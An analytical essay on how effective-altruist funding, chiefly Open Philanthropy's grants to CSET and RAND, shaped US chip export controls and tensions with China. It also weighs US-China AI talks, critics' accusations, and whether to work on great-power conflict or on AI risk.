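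### What talking can cost

The objection that talks give a rival more time is strongest when a government holds back a useful measure to keep the talks going. Washington's reported delay in blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies shows how this could happen. If the delay let those companies buy chips they would otherwise have gone without, the effort to keep diplomacy smooth helped a rival.

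The events of November suggest that talks with China need not require large concessions. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the same week that Trump met Xi, and the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That reassures people who fear that talking to China means giving in to it, but it also means that these talks do little about the AI race.

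Participants in Track II talks may also lie, spy or be arrested on false charges, according to Founders Pledge. Organisers can reduce these risks by meeting in third countries, warning participants about what not to reveal, and asking for evidence of any claim about a country's AI. These measures don't make the talks safe for a Chinese scientist who says something the authorities dislike.

Talks might also take the place of binding limits. A government under pressure to do something about AI can announce a dialogue, win praise for it and change nothing. Kratsios has more or less said that the American government doesn't want its dialogue to grow into anything larger. The 1963 test ban is a warning, because it ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, which was what most alarmed the public, and the two countries then went on testing underground for decades.

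Supporters can answer that binding limits aren't on offer, so there is nothing yet for talks to replace. They can also point out that Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline less than seven weeks before signing the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis led to both agreements, so the hotline didn't cause the treaty, but it didn't prevent it either.

The 2026 talks could lead to further action or substitute for it, depending on what the two governments do next. They could start with a drill in which each sends the other a mock warning about a runaway AI and times the reply. This would test whether each government responds, at almost no cost and without revealing secrets.

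## What the movement funded and argued for, and what critics said

Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Brookings dialogue on military AI. Open Philanthropy, for years the main funder of work on AI risk, gave about $100 million to a Washington think tank whose researchers called for tighter limits on selling chip technology to China. Several of those researchers then joined the Biden administration and helped write the October 2022 export controls. The debate among effective altruists over whether those controls made war more likely is therefore partly about the effects of their own movement's funding.

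### The grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in January 2019 with $55 million over five years (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). It added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August, bringing the total to $101.9 million. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put all of Open Philanthropy's grants on extreme risks from AI at $330 million by 2023, so CSET received nearly a third. When CSET announced the August increase, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

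Open Philanthropy's reasons for the first grant resembled the arguments its critics later made. It thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It warned that the "single-minded pursuit" of superiority could make the worst risks of AI much worse, and it named arms races and first strikes among the dangers. It hoped that well-informed advisers would make officials more careful.

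Open Philanthropy also listed as reservations that useful advice might not be possible yet and that CSET might attract regulators to AI too early. It didn't list the possibility that CSET's advice would sharpen the rivalry with China. It did say it would need to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, left. Matheny went to the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave the $38.9 million that August. It may well have reconsidered and decided that CSET still merited support.

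Matheny later became president of RAND, and donations followed him there from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend as Matheny chose. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, part of which Matheny put into a new research centre on China. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, compiled from tax filings, lists nine grants from Good Ventures over 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million. RAND has since published some of the best work on how a race for AI could lead to a preventive attack, so money for a defence think tank doesn't always buy hawkish advice. The grant records don't show whether these gifts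 paid for that work.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government. It gave the Horizon Institute for Public Service its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI and biotechnology, and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* lists Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department, RAND and Brookings among the hosts.

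In October 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington and that they were already taking part in negotiations over AI laws. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The word seems too strong for an organisation that publishes its grants, although a lobbyist or voter who met one of these fellows might not have known who paid them.

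### What is known about the chip controls

CSET staff argued publicly for controls before they had the power to impose them. In September 2020 Matheny urged a congressional committee to support controls, coordinated with allies, on the machines that make advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote CSET reports that made a similar case. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. As early as the presidential transition, the group had instructions to work on controls for chip-making equipment, and it later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect.

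Gregory Allen, the CSIS analyst whose account of the controls Clare summarised in 2022, told The Wire China that two institutions outside government, CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had the most influence on the policy. Congress created the commission as an advisory body in 2018, and Matheny was a member.

So people from CSET mattered a great deal. Critics often make three further claims, and these rest on inference:

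- *The controls would not have happened without CSET.* This is doubtful. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei, pressed the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales, and begun to block foreign goods made with American technology. President Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China. CSET's alumni may still have made the controls broader, or brought them forward. A few months could matter, because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100.
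- *Open Philanthropy wanted the controls.* Its explanation of the 2019 grant doesn't mention them. A donor that gives general support doesn't choose which reports officials will use. But CSET's researchers had called for controls before the grant of August 2021, so Open Philanthropy at least didn't regard this as a reason to stop.
- *The officials acted because they feared misaligned AI.* This is unlikely, since Jake Sullivan's stated aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China.

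The first claim determines how much credit or blame the donors deserve. Suppose similar controls had a 70% chance of happening without CSET and a 90% chance with it. CSET then deserves credit or blame for a fifth of the controls' expected effects. Campos and Schiff describe the same problem with Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped to speed up AI. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have gained Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's safety work. A donor can't fairly argue that the same thing would have happened anyway only when a grant turns out badly. The more likely the controls were without CSET, the less blame its funders deserve for any extra hostility, and the less credit they deserve for any delay to Chinese AI.

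### Did effective altruists stoke tension with China?

The socialist magazine Jacobin made this accusation in May 2023 and again in February 2024. The first article called Eric Schmidt and other prominent supporters of the controls longtermists, and claimed that the controls had wrecked supply chains without slowing Chinese AI. The second, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, said the controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

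Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found several mistakes in the first article. One pointed out that China had perhaps a tenth of the chip market, that most chip factories had spare capacity, and that the article blamed the controls for both a shortage of chips and a glut. The reader also thought Schmidt was not a longtermist and had mainly helped speed up AI. But the reader agreed that CSET had contributed a lot to the controls, and that the increase in tension was real and worrying. The reader added that whether CSET's work looked good in advance probably depended on how dangerous one thought AI was.

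That concession matters more than the corrections. Jacobin was wrong about supply chains, but its central complaint was that the movement had helped make two nuclear powers more hostile to each other, and a well-informed defender accepted much of that complaint.

Another commenter objected to leaving Schmidt out of the account. They argued that organisations that began with longtermist ideas kept becoming competitors in the AI race, so longtermists shouldn't disown everyone whose work turns out to be harmful. This is partly fair, because a movement that spreads an idea should care what people do with it, whether or not they are members. But many people worry about AI for reasons unrelated to longtermism, and the movement can't be responsible for all of them.

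Some forum users were harsher than Jacobin. One called export controls a declaration of hostility and could hardly imagine a worse policy for someone who wanted to prevent an arms race. This commenter argued that the controls also reduced what each country would lose by racing, because they separated the two economies. Another said that people in the movement had celebrated the controls as a great success, and that this was one reason to expect the movement's later AI policy work to do more harm than good. For this commenter, a bigger reason was the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was the movement's best-known supporter.

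CSET's defenders answered that it had a reputation for opposing escalation. Its early research found that Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, and its supporters valued this research because they thought false fears could start an arms race. Helen Toner, its first director of strategy, had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing and has often argued against hawkish views. The defenders saw the controls as a mixed case, since they held China back without speeding up American AI. A critic replied that every argument they had read for the controls was about beating China.

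Both descriptions of CSET can be accurate. It published more than a hundred reports, and officials could use the ones that suited them. Even its calming research, which gave evidence that China was behind, could lead an official either to relax or to conclude that the United States had a lead worth defending and that China depended on foreign machines to catch up.

### The opposite accusation

In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration began to attack effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks had described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could handicap the United States. Forlini (2026) reported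 in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

The following month, Wang (2026) made a related charge in a student newspaper at Stanford. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown through a network of political action committees, charities and research groups. Groups that share donors and goals usually do coordinate. Their coordination is a good reason to ask who pays for a campaign, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

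The strength of the claim that the movement weakens America against China depends on how long the proposed rules would delay American AI. In 2022, people from a think tank funded by effective altruists helped impose sweeping restrictions on Chinese technology, which counts against the claim.

Parts of the technology industry have complained about those restrictions. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but argues that cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market will harm national security. A spokesperson for Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in selling chips, told The Wire China that commercial chip sales were no more threatening than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks. The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) points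 out how odd this position looks next to other AI leaders' warnings that China is an existential threat.

So "weakening America" can mean restraining American AI companies or their sales to China. Many effective altruists favour both, and someone who believes that the United States should build and sell as much AI as possible has good reason to oppose them. Having critics on both sides doesn't mean the movement struck the right balance, because some members pushed for confrontation and others for restraint, and each group deserves criticism for its own position.

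### Three theories of change

These accusations concern different parts of the movement because its members have tried at least three ways of making AI safer, each expected to work through different steps.

| Approach | How it is supposed to work |
|---|---|
| Win over the security establishment | Donors fund experts. Officials come to trust them and hire some of them. The government then takes the dangers of AI seriously and acts carefully. |
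| Apply public pressure | Campaigners explain the danger. Voters become worried. Politicians who want their votes pass laws that slow AI down. |
| Build ties with China | Scientists from both countries meet and agree on the dangers. They advise their own governments, which then agree on limits. |

#### Winning over the security establishment

This approach has had the most influence so far, so its failures could also do the most damage. The experts tell officials that AI will be enormously powerful and that nobody knows how to control it. Officials whose job is to keep the United States ahead of its rivals will find the first claim much easier to use, and if they accept it and ignore the second, the warning will have given them a reason to race.

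Advisers may also adapt to their surroundings. One forum commenter suspected that people in Washington are heavily penalised for saying that AI will be powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it, so those who work there gradually stop saying it. The same person had heard that many policy staff close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but put only even odds on this being true. Such rumours are not conclusive, but the pressure the commenter described is plausible, since a policy adviser whom nobody wants to hear from will soon need another job.

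In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program." A forum user searched its witness list for people connected to effective altruism and found two, both from CSET. The user skimmed their testimony, and neither witness seemed clearly for or against a race. This limited evidence suggests that the movement neither persuaded the commission to make its recommendation nor argued hard against it.

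This kind of influence also tends to end when the people who have it leave. The Wire China reports that the second Trump administration gutted the National Security Council and lost many of the specialists who understood the controls. China continued to resent the controls after the people who designed them had left.

#### Public pressure

Campos and Schiff describe the AI risk movement as led by elites, unlike mass movements such as environmentalism, although a growing part of it has turned to public campaigning. The two approaches hinder each other. In the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore's view that many of the movement's institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because doing so could jeopardise their influence.

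Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Hostility to AI seems to have grown after the administration started attacking effective altruists, but the attacks may have had little to do with it, since the news was full of alarming incidents with AI agents at about the same time.

Public pressure can backfire in several ways. American voters can slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so a successful campaign might shorten the American lead without making China more careful. If one party adopts AI safety as its cause, the other may start to oppose even cheap precautions. And a frightened public might demand that its own country build advanced AI first, much as fear of a missile gap during the Cold War led the United States to build more missiles.

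The movement's funding complicates this approach further. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take the lead. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of money depends on two AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and other large funders hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low".

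A campaign that slowed AI down could therefore make its donors much poorer. This doesn't show that any donor has held back for that reason. But building up some savings outside AI would be wise, partly so that grantees could criticise the companies without worrying about their budgets. Another person Chen consulted suggested that losing the money might not matter much, since less of it would be needed if AI had stalled.

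#### Ties with China

Dialogues between scientists can damage the participants' careers. An American who spends years building trust in Beijing may find it harder to get a security clearance or to be taken seriously by officials in Washington. That could also make them less useful as a go-between, since the most useful go-between is someone both governments will listen to.

The success of the first approach also makes this one harder. A Chinese scientist invited by Western donors might reasonably ask whether the same donors paid for the think tank whose alumni wrote the chip controls. Even if they didn't, the invitation comes from the same movement. Funders who support both approaches should count this effect among the downsides of the more aggressive one.

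#### What happens if people believe only half the message?

For all three approaches, a donor can test a message before funding it by asking what someone would do if they believed only the convenient half. The message "AI will decide who runs the world, and nobody can control it" does badly, because a person who believes only the first half will race to build AI. "AI companies should report serious accidents, because the next one may be worse" does much better. Someone who doubts that the next accident will be worse might still want the reports, and collecting them doesn't threaten the Chinese government.

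### Is it better to work on war or on AI?

In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare rates great-power conflict as "Recommended" and counts it among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. But he thinks most people would do more good by working on a specific risk, such as a biotechnology catastrophe. His best guess is that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount.

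But he also sees an advantage in working on conflict, because lower tension would reduce five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. If this work made a tenth as much progress on each of the five as direct work makes on one, it would do half as much good in total. This fits his conclusion that a person should choose to work on war only if they would be at least two or three times more effective at it, perhaps because they speak Mandarin or already work in diplomacy.

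#### How crowded is each field?

Clare also argues that far more people already work on war than on existential risks from AI. He assumes that 250,000 US government employees deal with issues related to great-power conflict and that 5% of their effort goes to the problems that matter most here, which is equivalent to 12,500 people. He applies the same 5% to another 10,000 people in universities and think tanks, which adds 500. He compares this total of 13,000 with an earlier estimate of about 400 people working on those AI risks.

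If the value of an extra person is inversely proportional to the number already working on a problem, and the problems are otherwise equally hard, then one more person on AI risk is worth about 32 times as much as one more on war. This estimate overlaps with the tenfold guess, so multiplying the two would count the same advantage twice.

Both counts are weak. The 5% is a guess, and if the true share is 1%, the total is 2,600, only six or seven times the number working on AI. The figure of 400 is also old, and if the number has since grown to 4,000, the original ratio of 32 falls to about three. Most of the 13,000 also know little about AI. The number of people who understand both advanced AI and US-China relations must be tiny, and Clare says such people are sorely needed.

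#### What would reverse the conclusion

Treating the five risks as equal is convenient but unrealistic. Someone who thinks AI is by far the largest should weight them by size. To keep this simple, leave out every danger except war and AI, and suppose that the same work reduces war and hostility in equal proportion. Working on war is then the better choice if

**(harm from war + harm from AI that hostility causes) ÷ total harm from AI > how many times harder it is to make progress on war**

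The table uses estimates from earlier sections and assumes that hostility causes a third of the harm from AI, though there is no evidence for that number. The last two rows use the war from the earlier examples, which has a 45% chance of happening by 2100 and would kill 240 million people.

| What counts as harm | Left side | Better choice if war is ten times harder |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: 10% from AI, 2% from war | 0.5 | AI |
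| Existential risk: 0.12% from AI, 2% from war | 17 | War |
| Existential risk: 0.12% from AI, 0.05% from war | 0.8 | AI |
| Expected deaths: 10% chance that AI kills everyone | 0.5 | AI |
| Expected deaths: 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity | 7 | AI |

For someone who puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, working on AI is the better choice even if the two problems are equally hard. The assumption about hostility can have little effect on this result, because even if hostility caused all of the risk from AI, the left side in the first row would rise only to 1.2.

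The choice is closer for people who think AI is less dangerous or who care mainly about deaths this century. In the last row, preventing war is the better choice if it is six times harder than reducing AI risk, rather than ten times, and nobody can measure difficulty that precisely. An unusually good project could also reverse the conclusion, because Clare's tenfold guess is about the field as a whole. A neglected technical fix for a nuclear warning system, for example, might be far easier than improving relations between two governments.

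Donors still have reason to consider how a project affects tension between the great powers. Clare's guess is about how hard it is to reduce the risk of war, and raising that risk may be much easier. Even a donor who is right to spend nothing on preventing war could do a lot of harm by funding AI work that frightens China.

#### Dividing the money

Founders Pledge prefers projects with little downside, which is sensible given how uncertain the field is. Clare notes that scholars of international relations still disagree about basic questions such as when deterrence works, so few foreign policy actions are clearly good. Research on safety culture in government is one of the safer choices. But a donor who funds only harmless projects may never affect the most important decisions.

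Someone worried about AI could reasonably put most of their money into work that makes AI safer without holding any country back. Some should go to the few people who understand both AI and great-power politics. Projects that confront China should meet a higher standard, and their supporters should commit in advance to what would count as failure, using signs like those suggested for chip controls.

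Smaller grants also make it easier to change course. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, includes international coordination among its subjects and gives a typical grant size of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. By contrast, CSET's founding grant averaged $11 million a year for five years. A new think tank probably needs that sort of commitment to hire good people, but it leaves the donor with much less control if the think tank gives advice the donor didn't expect.

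Clare suspects that implementing policies is more of a bottleneck than research, and he expects people in this field to do most of their good by improving decisions case by case. So a person's judgement matters more than their support for any particular policy, and judgement is hard for outsiders to assess. Ben Buchanan, one of the CSET alumni who worked on the chip controls, had written a book about how states that hack each other for defensive reasons can frighten one another into conflict, so few people were better prepared to see how the controls might look to Beijing.
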